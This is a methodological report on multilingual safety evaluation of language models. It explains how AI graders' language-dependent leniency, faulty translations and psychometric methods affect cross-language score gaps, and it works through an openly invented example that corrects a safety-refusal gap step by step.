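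The AI grader's verdicts differed from human verdicts more in some languages than in others, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Japanese has far more training text than Telugu, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the gaps.

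The way models refuse may have contributed to the gaps. In Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions for doing harm. In Japanese, French, Korean and Farsi, they avoided refusing directly because that would be impolite. A grader could easily misread either kind of answer. But these patterns also occurred in languages with smaller gaps, so they can't fully explain the results either.

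The human graders complicate the comparison. Each institute had its own people annotate between one and three languages, and most languages had few annotators. The human graders therefore mostly differed from one language to another, while the AI grader worked in all of them. If the Japanese annotators were stricter than the others, the AI grader would disagree with them more often even if it applied the same standard in every language. The exercise's main measure, the share of answers on which the AI and human verdicts differed, doesn't show which grader was stricter.

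*IndicSafe* (2026) used 18 bilingual annotators, each fluent in English and at least one Indic language, to check GPT-4o's judgments of 3,000 answers about sensitive topics. The kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.63 across languages, which is reasonable agreement for such a task. Many disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether an answer was unsafe or merely ambiguous. An evaluator who wants to correct a score gap would also need to know how often GPT-4o was more lenient than the annotators in each language.

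The institutes changed the design for a later exercise on AI agents in English and eight other languages. They used two AI graders and translated the grading instructions into the language of the task (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). A second grader can reveal some problems, but not a bias that both graders share. Because the instructions changed language along with the answers, a shift in the scores could come from either.

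### Who checks the graders?

Researchers often check AI graders, but frequently in a language other than the one being graded. The survey that cites the GPT-4 study examined 33 papers that used AI graders in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages. Of these, 23 compared the grader with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, and two checked only whether its verdicts were consistent. The other eight did not check the grader, including three that used it to grade answers in low-resource languages.

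In the count of 23, "at least one language" can mean English alone. One team built a grader for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Such a check provides almost no evidence about a score gap, because the evaluator needs to know how the grader's severity differs between French and English. Fifteen of the papers also used only one family of models for grading, so their results could not show even the differences that a second grader would reveal.

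The graders in these studies are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. The newest include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both among their developers' cheaper models, and none of the studies tested a flagship model from the second half of 2026. Stronger graders may well make fewer mistakes. In Yin's experiment, the verdicts of the two most accurate graders in English also changed least in Chinese.

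It is less clear that severity will even out as models improve. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test on safety-related answers with two newer graders. Average scores differed between languages by up to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and up to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers. Both differences were larger than the roughly half a point found for the older graders.

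## Which psychometric methods carry over to language models, and which do not?

School testing relies on thousands of students who answer independently and haven't seen the questions before. Evaluators of language models have perhaps a hundred models to test, many of them closely related, and some may have been trained on the English questions. But evaluators can give a model the same test in two languages without the first attempt affecting the second, which they can't do with a student.

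### A hundred models are not a hundred students

In PISA 2022, a country that tested on computers had to sample 42 students from each of at least 150 schools, or 6,300 students. The OECD's scaling model assumes that students answer independently of one another and that their abilities come from a common distribution. Sampling weights make the results represent a defined population, the country's 15-year-olds.

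Language models have no such population. Dhar and colleagues chose their small models from the top instruction-tuned ones (those trained to follow instructions) on a public leaderboard, provided they ran on the team's test software. Sühr and colleagues note that this leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few base models. They ask what a representative sample of models would be and leave the question open.

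Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly

1 / √(N · p · (1 − p))

where N is the number of test-takers and p the share who answer correctly. PISA designed its adaptive mathematics and reading tests to collect more than 250 responses to every item in every country. On an item that half the test-takers get right, the standard error is 0.13 logits with 250 students and 0.20 with 100 models. With separate test-takers in each language, a shift in difficulty becomes significant at about 0.35 logits with 250 per language and 0.55 with 100. Large DIF on the ETS scale starts at about 0.64 logits, so 100 independent models would be enough to find the worst items.

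But models are not independent. Suppose the 100 models form ten families of ten, each built on one base model. If a base model never learned the Swahili word for "discount", all ten models built on it will probably fail an item that uses the word, whatever their general ability. Suppose also that the errors of two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 models provide only as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.38 instead of 0.20. A significance test that doesn't correct for this will flag about 31% of sound items instead of 5%.

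Dhar and colleagues took their standard errors from the fitted Rasch model, which assumes that responses are independent at a given ability. Those standard errors may be too small, so some of the flagged items may be false alarms. They could also be too large, because the same models took both versions. A quirk that affects a family equally in English and Swahili cancels out of the shift, but a formula for two separate groups of test-takers does not account for this and makes the standard error too large. An evaluator can address both problems by drawing whole families at random, with replacement, and repeating the analysis many times to see how much each item's shift varies. With only a handful of families, even this gives only a rough answer.

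The choice of models can also change the shift itself. Suppose an item is 1.5 logits harder in Swahili for the descendants of one base model and no harder for the rest. Its average shift is about 0.9 logits if that family makes up 60% of the sample, but 0.3 if it makes up 20%. On a leaderboard, these proportions depend on which base models are popular with developers.

Dhar and colleagues could test only difficulty for DIF. Discrimination varied so much between languages that they found no anchors for it, and testing the guessing parameter would have required many more responses per item. They also warn that their estimates may not hold for larger, more capable models. An evaluator who repeated the analysis with 20 of the strongest models could detect only shifts above about 1.2 logits, even if none of the models were related.

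### More runs do not make more test-takers

Running each model many times produces more answer sheets but may not solve the shortage. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared students' answers with those of six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, which produced 120 answer sheets for each test.

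Chatbots and students performed very differently on some chemistry items. On an item about a series of changes to a solution, 92% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 43% of the students'. On an item that relied on visual models of a solution, the figures were 48% for chatbots and 92% for students. Logistic regression flagged both items. Two chemistry experts read the flagged items and concluded that chatbots did relatively well on rule-based reasoning and relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts did not examine the unflagged items, which may have had the same features.

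To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times and repeated the analysis. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged many items at least once. Logistic regression flagged no items on the entrance exam and three on the chemistry test, each in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. Success on those three items barely correlated with scores on the rest of the test. They therefore recommend using logistic regression and leaving out such items.

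This check probably makes the method look safer than it is. The replacement groups were made up of different students, whereas the chatbot group was six models with 20 similar answer sheets each. A fairer check would pick six students and copy each one's answers 20 times with small changes. On an item that half of all students get right, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points among 120 different students, but about 20 points among six students copied 20 times each. The repeated runs can support conclusions about these six chatbots, but not about chatbots in general.

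Comparisons between languages raise the same issue. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality and moral attitudes, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Some of its analyses counted all 90 runs as observations. Its comparison of the three models from Chinese companies with the other six more cautiously counted only the nine models. There are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, so the smallest p-value this comparison could produce was 1/84, or about 0.012, before any correction for testing 20 traits.

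Suppose that, on a mathematics test with the same design, the gap between languages has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across models and 0.2 across runs of one model. The standard error of the average gap is √(0.5²/9 + 0.2²/45) = 0.17. Even a million runs per model would leave it at 0.17. If the evaluator instead treats the 45 pairs of runs as separate test-takers, the standard error comes out at 0.08, less than half the correct value.

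### What taking both versions can settle

Psychometricians sometimes give both versions of a test to bilingual students. *Using Bilingual Examinees to Evaluate the Comparability of Test Structure* (Sukin, Sireci and Lan Ong, 2015) analyzed the results of 505 Malaysian ninth-graders who took a 40-item mathematics test in Malay and English. Because students remember questions, about half took the English version first and the rest took the Malay version first, with three weeks in between. An earlier analysis of the same data flagged 7 items for DIF, according to *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*, a review of such methods by Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025). Putting the two versions on one scale required an adjustment of two points with the flagged items and one point without them.

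Students scored about one point higher on average in Malay than in English. Sukin and colleagues found no significant difference between the averages, but their statistical test treated the Malay and English scores as if they came from different students. If students' scores in the two languages had a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison would have had a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the one-point difference would have been significant.

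Language models make pairing much easier. Shao and colleagues sent every question as a separate request with no conversation history, so the models had no access to earlier questions and did not need a three-week break.

However, pairing does not make a model equally able in both languages. The Malaysian students were native speakers of Malay who learned mathematics in English. Sukin and colleagues considered them highly proficient in both languages and therefore attributed differences in performance to the test versions. According to Badham and colleagues, this design assumes that the bilingual students are about equally proficient in both languages and that they represent the monolingual students who will later take the test. An evaluator studying one particular model doesn't need the second assumption, but can't make the first, because the evaluator is trying to find out whether the model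 is equally proficient in both languages. The Rasch model must still include separate abilities for English and Swahili, and a lower ability in Swahili still looks the same as a uniformly harder Swahili test.

Matching on total scores loses the pairing between a model's answers in the two languages. A model that gets 80 items right in English and 68 in Swahili falls into a different score group in each language, so its English answers are compared with the Swahili answers of stronger models that scored 80 in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues call matching on ability "ill-defined" in this setting because language itself affects how well models perform, so they used anchor items instead.

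Pairing is much more useful when the language stays the same. If an evaluator corrects a Swahili question and gives both wordings to the same model many times, any consistent change in its success rate must come from the wording, because the model's ability in Swahili hasn't changed. This is why the repairs to MGSM could show how much of a gap came from faulty items. Sühr and colleagues regard such direct experiments as an advantage of machine learning over psychology. To make models' preparation more equal, they also suggest holding the training data fixed or giving every model the same extra training on the task before a test.

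Repeated testing can also provide a baseline. Researchers for Israel's university entrance test linked different forms of the test both within a language and through the Hebrew original. Badham and colleagues report that, for one target language, the discrepancies across languages were about ten times as large as those within it. For a language model, the evaluator can rephrase the English questions and measure how much the results change. If translating an item into Swahili changes its success rate no more than rephrasing it in English does, there is little reason to blame the translation.

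### A Swahili mathematics test measures two abilities

PISA's scaling model assumes that a single ability explains how students perform on all the items in a subject. A Swahili mathematics test requires both mathematics and Swahili, and wordy questions require more Swahili than short ones.

Suppose the translation is perfect, but a group of models has weak Swahili, which lowers their performance by 0.3 logits on short questions and 1.2 on wordy ones. If half the questions are wordy, the average drop is 0.75 logits. A DIF analysis that aligns the two versions by average difficulty would treat those 0.75 logits as lower ability. It would then report the wordy questions as 0.45 logits too hard and the short ones as 0.45 too easy. If the evaluator deleted the wordy questions as faulty, the estimated gap would fall from 0.75 to 0.3 logits, even though the models' Swahili had not improved.

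A group of models fluent in Swahili would show no DIF on the same questions. DIF can therefore depend on the test-takers as much as on the translation, so an item flagged with one set of models may show no DIF with another.

Equal total scores can also hide different strengths. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 on chemistry, so a model with extra training in law could outscore one much better at chemistry. They conclude that we can't assume measurement invariance even between models working in the same language. Fitting a separate ability for each subject or for language would help, but would require more data from a pool that is already small.

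### Tests that are too easy or already familiar

An item that every model answers correctly in both languages provides no information about DIF. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a score group with no wrong answers adds zero to both sums. Items that nearly every model solves provide little information. If 98 of 100 independent models get an item right in English, the number in Swahili would have to fall to about 91, a drop of almost 1.6 logits, before the shift was significant.

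PISA reduces this problem by giving strong students harder questions. In mathematics, it also assigned a random quarter of students to questions that did not adapt to their performance, so that every question received answers from students of all abilities. An evaluator of strong models similarly needs harder questions than MGSM's.

Starting a new conversation for each question doesn't remove what a model learned in training. If the model has already seen some of the English questions and answers, those items will show DIF, but if it has seen all of them and benefits equally on each, it will appear more able in English. Changing the order of the versions doesn't help, because the model saw the English version before the evaluation began. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that prior exposure may explain some of the newer chatbots' high scores.

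Badham and colleagues describe simultaneous development, in which a multilingual team writes each item and immediately adapts it to the other languages, with no finished source version. This could help because a model can't have memorized the English versions if the team keeps all versions private. The model will still have been trained on far more mathematics in English than in Swahili, but any advantage from that is part of the difference in ability the evaluator wants to measure.

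### When the evaluator cares about one model

PISA is designed to describe groups of students. For each student and subject, its analysts draw ten "plausible values", which are possible levels of ability given the student's answers and background. The OECD warns against using these values to draw conclusions about individual students. But a developer who wants to know why its new model scores lower in Swahili needs a conclusion about an individual model. The developer can use the average DIF among 100 small models to choose which items to inspect, but not to determine whether those items were harder for the new model.

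The evaluator can still compare the model's results on the same items in both languages. Suppose it solves 62 of 100 items in both languages, 18 only in English, 6 only in Swahili and 14 in neither. The scores are again 80% in English and 68% in Swahili. A paired analysis gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 21 points for the gap, whereas treating the items as two unrelated sets would give about 0 to 24. Repeated runs can then show which items the model reliably solves more often in one language. An item that it solves in 19 of 20 English runs and 3 of 20 Swahili runs is worth reading.

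Shao and colleagues subtracted each model's English response to an item from its Chinese response. They explicitly do not interpret the differences as conventional DIF, because they had not adjusted for an underlying trait. That seems right. For example, the models generally expressed more respect for authority in Chinese, which would affect many items about authority even if every translation were perfect.

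Missing answers can also distort these comparisons. Shao and colleagues asked each question up to five times until they got a valid answer. Even so, 17.2% of the English items and 9.5% of the Chinese ones remained unanswered. For the model Kimi-K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. If an evaluator counts missing answers as wrong, a model looks less able in the language where more answers are missing. If the evaluator drops them, the model's scores in the two languages cover different items.

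### Should anyone give human tests to a model?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI. Test developers choose and calibrate items according to how a particular human population answers them. A language model's answers still produce a score, but the items may relate to each other differently, and the trait the test is meant to measure may not exist in models. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which has no pulse even if the monitor displays a number.

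Sühr and colleagues give personality tests as an example. Human averages on a common questionnaire lie near the middle of its five-point scale. Some items are scored in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option can also average near the middle. A human-looking average is therefore weak evidence that a model has a personality. They want researchers to develop tests for traits on which models differ, and to check that these tests work the same way for different models.

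Sühr and colleagues also discuss a reply based on Moritz Hardt's 2025 defense of benchmarks. Hardt argues that a benchmark can rank models reliably without measuring a human trait. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this defense for rankings of models trained on the same data. But it doesn't help much with a gap between languages, because the gap is a difference between two accuracy figures, and accuracy did change in the rebuilt tests.

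A stronger reply is that comparing languages doesn't require measuring a human trait. The evaluator wants to know whether a model solves the same problems less often in Swahili, and can calibrate the items using models instead of people. Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for measurement invariance before comparing groups, so their argument supports using psychometric methods on models. But it also counts against reusing anchor items or difficulty estimates from student data. Students and chatbots had trouble with different chemistry items, so an item that is equally hard for students in two languages may not be equally hard for a model in both.

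### Verdicts on six methods

Multi-group factor analysis, the usual way to test metric and scalar invariance, is the least suitable of these methods. A test with 250 items has 31,125 pairs of items, and 100 models are far too few to estimate how each pair is related. Badham and colleagues note that the exact equality the method requires rarely holds even for students. They describe a more flexible procedure, called alignment, that allows small differences between groups. A good fit could also be misleading. Sühr and colleagues point out that scores on different benchmarks may rise together simply because some models were trained with more computing power and data. Almost any set of questions might then seem to measure a single ability.

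| Method | Does it carry over? | What must change | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Partly, as a way to find suspect items | Use many models, resample whole families, and don't count repeated runs as new test-takers | Each score group contains few models, and their errors are related |
| IRT with group-specific parameters | Partly, for difficulty | Read an item before giving it separate parameters | A hundred related models can't support reliable tests of discrimination, and weak Swahili can look like a faulty item |
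| Multi-group factor analysis | Mostly not | Combine items into a few topic scores and allow small differences between languages | There are more items than models, and topic scores hide faults in single items |
| Many-facet models | Yes, for comparing graders | Have every AI grader score answers in both languages, and add outside evidence about their shared severity | AI graders can easily work in every language, but the model can't detect a bias they all share |
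| Translation verification | Yes, almost unchanged | Also check the answer key, number formats and scoring script | It examines the text, so it needs no sample of test-takers |
| Common answers for graders | Yes, and more easily than with people | Prepare each answer in both languages and have bilingual people check that the versions are equally good | An AI grader can score thousands of answers in both languages, while few human graders can read both |

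## How can an evaluator attribute an observed gap, step by step?

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model refuses harmful requests as reliably in a target language as in English. The model answers 2,500 English prompts and their translations once each. An AI grader then passes 90% of the answers as safe in English and 86% in the target language. The steps below show that this invented 4-point gap is misleading, because the model adds 7.2 points to it and faulty translations add 3.0, while lenient grading in the target language subtracts 6.2.

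### 1. State what the score should cover

The evaluators first decide whether command of the target language is part of what they are measuring. Here it is, because they want to know how safe the model is for people who write to it in that language. Dangerous instructions therefore count against the model if it gave them because it misread the request, but not if it gave them because a translator changed the request.

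The evaluators also need a rule for scoring incoherent answers. In the joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, models produced more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the participants added an "N.A." label for cases that fitted neither verdict. Incoherent answers rarely help anyone do harm, so a model's poor command of a language could make it look safer in that language. In the example, an answer counts as safe if it gives no usable help with a harmful request, and the evaluators report the number of incoherent answers separately.

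### 2. Check that the software reads every answer and verdict

The software that reads the grader's verdicts can fail more often in one language than in another. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), the search pattern had to accept RESULT in English, RESULTADO in Spanish and EMAITZA in Basque as the tag before the score. It also required at least 90 characters before the tag. The same rule could reject short but complete verdicts in Chinese, where 90 characters carry much more content than in English.

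A response can also contain no verdict for the software to find. Yin had to raise the output limit for DeepSeek, which often reasoned at length before giving its verdict. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as a grader for their human-rights scenarios, but it refused more than half the time.

Suppose the first run in the example gave only 83% in the target language because the software counted 75 passes as failures when the verdict used a translated word for "safe". Fixing this raises the score to 86%. The evaluators should count missing verdicts separately in each language and read some of the raw output.

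### 3. Have bilingual reviewers check the items

Reviewers should compare every translated prompt and its scoring guide with the English original before they see any scores. If they looked mainly at prompts the model had failed, they would find more of the faults that lower its score than of those that raise it.

In one English prompt, the user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account, but the translator leaves out "neighbor's". In reply to the translated prompt, the model helps the user get into their own account, and the grader, following the English guide, marks the answer unsafe.

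An accurate translation can also be unsuitable. Canadian participants in the joint exercise noticed that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Reviewers therefore need to know local law and customs as well as the language.

In the example, the reviewers find no faults in the English prompts but flag and correct 250 of the translations. The evaluators keep both versions so they can measure the effect of the faults later. If they only wanted a fair score, they could replace the faulty prompts and rerun the test now.

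### 4. Give the grader the same answers in both languages

The evaluators take 200 English answers that several people agree are safe and 200 that they agree are unsafe. Translators translate them into the target language, keeping any harmful content intact. The AI grader passes 98% of the safe answers and 10% of the unsafe ones in English, but 97% and 38% in translation. If the translations are good, the grader is much more lenient toward unsafe answers in the target language.

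The joint exercise suggests that such a grader might miss harmful content when an answer opens with a warning. People and the AI grader disagreed most often about answers of this kind. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning, but the human grader judged that the answer encouraged the test.

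At this point, improving the grader's instructions or replacing the grader may take less work than correcting its scores later. A revised or new grader needs testing on fresh answers, because tuning it to these 400 may not improve it on others. Suppose the evaluators in the example find nothing better.

### 5. Have people grade a random sample in each language

The model's own answers may differ from the translated ones, so people also grade 500 randomly chosen answers in each language. These people shouldn't see the AI grader's verdicts, because seeing a verdict pulls people toward it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations, acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the AI verdict.

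| | Safe, according to people | Unsafe, according to people | AI grader passes, of the safe | AI grader passes, of the unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 455 | about 45 | 98% | 10% |
| Target language | about 404 | about 96 | 97% | 40% |

These percentages are the grader's true pass rate and false pass rate. The AI grader and the people disagree on about 3% of the English answers and 10% of the non-English answers. The 10% is realistic, since disagreement in the joint exercise was 10.6% in Mandarin, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese.

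Favoring answers that the AI grader failed when choosing which ones people will grade would turn up more unsafe answers, but it would make the false pass rate look too low. Suppose people graded 250 passed and 250 failed answers in the target language. They would find about 229 unsafe answers, of which the grader had passed only 22, so the false pass rate would appear to be 10% instead of 40%. The evaluators could correct for this by weighting the answers to match the real mix of passes and failures, but a random sample avoids the problem.

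### 6. Correct the scores

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An AI grader passes some safe answers and some unsafe ones, so

pass rate = safe rate × true pass rate + (1 − safe rate) × false pass rate

Solving for the safe rate gives

safe rate = (pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

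The corrected score is (0.90 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 90.9% for English and (0.86 − 0.40) / (0.97 − 0.40) = 80.7% for the target language. The corrected gap is 10.2 points, so grader errors reduced the observed gap by 6.2 points.

The formula fails if the true and false pass rates are equal, because the denominator is zero. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, a test that is equally likely to be positive for true and false cases gives no information about how common the true cases are. The denominator, known as Youden's J, also determines how much the correction magnifies other errors. J is 0.88 in English and 0.57 in the target language, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes 1.1 points in English and 1.8 in the target language.

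Each language needs its own error rates. If the evaluators applied the English rates to both languages, they would estimate a score of 86.4% for the target language and a gap of 4.5 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates between two models can reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With shared error rates and Mistral Large as the grader, the corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

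### How many human grades are enough?

The uncertainty in a corrected rate comes from three sources: the AI grader's pass rate and its two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula for its variance:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + s² · t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

Here p is the pass rate on n answers that only the AI grader scored, s is the corrected safe rate, and t and f are the true and false pass rates. People judged m₁ answers safe and m₀ unsafe. With n = 2,000 and the 500 human grades, the three terms for the target language are 0.00006, 0.00009 and 0.00005. The largest term comes from the false pass rate, which was estimated from only 96 unsafe answers. Dividing the sum by 0.57² gives a variance of 0.00061 and a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the safe rate is about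 76% to 86%.

The English standard error is 1.1 points. If we treat the two languages as independent, the corrected gap has a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval of 4.9 to 15.5 points. The raw scores alone would give an interval of 2.2 to 5.8 points, which is narrower but does not contain the corrected gap.

With only 100 human grades per language, the interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 20 points. Unlimited AI grades would narrow the original margin only from 5.3 to 4.4 points, while collecting 2,000 human grades per language would narrow it to 3.8. More human grades are therefore the better choice, if the evaluators can afford them.

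A small number of unsafe answers can make the correction useless. In the audit of recommendations, one false pass rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. The simple interval above also becomes unreliable when counts are small. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count.

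Another option is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on thousands of resampled datasets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to compare peer reviews. Each of its 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, because reviews of the same paper are related, and drew new values for the grader's error rates. Evaluators whose prompts come from a few templates should likewise resample whole templates.

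### Combining human and AI grades

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human grades only to estimate error rates, although they also show directly how many answers are safe. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes use of this. It starts with the AI pass rate on the other 2,000 answers and subtracts the amount by which the AI grader exceeded the people on the sample. In the target language that is 86 − (86 − 80.7) = 80.7%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and gives the AI grades an adjustable weight:

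safe rate = human safe rate in the sample + weight × (AI pass rate on the other answers − AI pass rate on the sample)

If the AI grader is nearly useless, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human grades. In the example it is about 0.6 in both languages. All the methods give the same safe rates here, because the invented numbers match exactly, but they differ in precision:

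| Method, with 500 human grades per language | Standard error, English | Standard error, target language | 95% interval for the gap of 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.9 to 14.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.9 to 15.5 |
| PPI | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.5 to 13.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.9 to 13.5 |

In the target language, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the human grades alone. This can happen in practice too. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none of them made the corrected estimate more precise than the same number of human grades alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate was more precise even with the small GPT-4.1-mini as the grader.

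*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that no valid method using only these two sets of grades can beat PPI++ with the best weight. But PPI needs human grades from a random sample of the answers under study. The 400 fixed answers from step 4 are not such a sample, because half of them are unsafe. The AI grader passes 67.5% of their target-language versions, 17.5 points too many, so PPI would give 86 − 17.5 = 68.5%. Rogan-Gladen would give (0.86 − 0.38) / (0.97 − 0.38) = 81.4%, close to the right answer. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

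Evaluators with a random sample in each language should use PPI++ for the main estimate. They should still report the two error rates, which show what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

### 7. Test the items

The evaluators now run the 250 corrected prompts, and people grade the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Suppose 140 of the old answers and 215 of the new ones are safe. The 75 additional safe answers are 3.0% of the 2,500, so the target language's safe rate rises from 80.7% to 83.7%.

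This part of the split is fairly precise. If 85 answers changed from unsafe to safe and 10 changed the other way, the standard error is about 0.4 points. But a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, so it is better to run both wordings several times. The evaluators should also recheck the AI grader's error rates if they use it on the new answers, because a corrected prompt or scoring guide can change how well it grades.

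If the evaluators have results from many models, they can also use DIF analysis to look for faults the reviewers missed. A reviewer should read each flagged prompt before anyone changes it.

### 8. Treat what remains as the model's behavior

After the repairs, the gap is 90.9 − 83.7 = 7.2 points. Combining the PPI++ uncertainty with that of the repairs gives an interval of 3.8 to 10.6 points. The observed gap therefore splits as

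4.0 = 7.2 (model) + 3.0 (items) − 6.2 (hidden by the grader)

The evaluators measured the item and grader effects, then subtracted them from the gap to get the model's share. That share therefore includes any fault the reviewers missed, such as stilted wording throughout, and any difference in strictness between the two teams of human graders.

"The model" may also mean a whole product. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because a failure outside English could come from the model or the filters around it. If the evaluators tested a chatbot whose filter works only in English, retraining the model might not be the best way to close the gap.

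### Why the order of the steps can change the split

In the example, the evaluators corrected for the grader first. If they had repaired the prompts first and looked at the AI grader's scores again, the true safe rate would have been 83.7%, and the grader would have passed 0.837 × 97% + 0.163 × 40% = 87.7% of answers. The repairs would have appeared to add only 1.7 points, because the grader had already passed many of the unsafe answers that the repairs eliminated.

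| Order | Model | Items | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader first, then items | 7.2 | 3.0 | −6.2 |
| Items first, then grader | 7.2 | 1.7 | −4.9 |

The model's share is the same in both rows because both end with the same repaired prompts and corrected grades. The prompt and grader shares overlap, as they did for Gemini's Bengali score on MGSM. Correcting the grader first makes more sense if the evaluators want to know how many unsafe answers the faulty prompts caused. If they want to explain a change in a published AI-graded score, they should show the results of both correction orders.

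### When the human graders also differ

So far the example has treated human verdicts as correct, but people disagree too. Samway and colleagues had two people grade 100 answers on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to only 56 answers, though their scores were within one point of each other on 95. Such disagreement adds noise, but it distorts the gap only if one language's graders are stricter than the other's.

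The evaluators can calculate how large this difference would have to be to produce the remaining 7.2 points on its own. The target-language team would have to reject about 8% of the answers that the English team would consider safe. If that seems possible, bilingual graders should regrade part of both samples. Suppose they agree with the English team on average but accept 2 percentage points more of the target-language answers than the target-language team did. The part of the gap attributed to the model would then fall to 5.2 points, and the regrading would add some uncertainty.

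If each language has several graders, the evaluators could instead fit a many-facet Rasch model, provided that many people grade some of the same answers. The human scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used was built around 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each. A comparison between languages would also need bilingual graders to link the two sets of grades by grading answers in both languages.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers a similar problem in epidemiology, when no test for a disease is perfect. Epidemiologists can estimate the errors of several imperfect tests at once, but they commonly assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. If people and the AI grader both overlook harmful advice that follows a polite warning, that assumption will make both look more accurate than they are.

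Evaluators should document the human graders' language skills and expertise, and the population they represent, as the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* advises. The survey also notes that people may judge a text differently if they don't know its dialect.

### What to report when money runs out

Few evaluators can afford every step. In the example, each partial version would support a different statement:

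| Steps completed | What the evaluators can report |
|---|---|
| AI grades only | The AI grader passed 4 points fewer answers in the target language. The true safety gap is unknown. |
| AI grades and repaired prompts | The gap in AI grades fell to 2.3 points after repairs. The true gap is still unknown. |
| AI grades and fixed answers in both languages | The AI grader is more lenient in the target language. The true gap is probably larger than 4 points, perhaps about 9.5. |
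| AI grades and human samples in both languages | The model gave 10.2 points fewer safe answers (6.9 to 13.5). Faulty prompts may explain part of this. |
| All steps | About 7.2 points (3.8 to 10.6) come from the model, if the human graders were equally strict. |

The second row shows the most dangerous case. Evaluators who spend their whole budget on better translations would see the gap nearly halve. They might then conclude that the model is almost as safe in the other language as in English, when it is 7.2 points less safe.

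If evaluators can afford human grades in only one language, the target language is usually the better choice. In the example, correcting only the target-language score would give a gap of 9.3 points, while correcting only the English score would give 4.9. Correcting only the target-language score works because the grader is accurate in English. Evaluators can sometimes check that accuracy cheaply with existing human-graded answers.

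An evaluator without any human grades can report a range. If the evaluator thinks the grader's false pass rate in the target language could be from 10% to 40%, and its true pass rate is 97%, the safe rate is between 80.7% and 87.4%. Skipping the human sample is riskier when the test is of an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a later joint test in which AI graders often disagreed with people about agents' behavior and could not reliably replace human graders.

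Whatever the budget, an evaluator should report the raw pass rates, the number of human grades in each language, both error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Fiedler also recommends reporting Youden's J for each group and the difference between groups, and weakening the claim when J is low or the difference is large. The Frontier Model Forum advises breaking results down by language and type of harm, and reporting how much graders disagreed.

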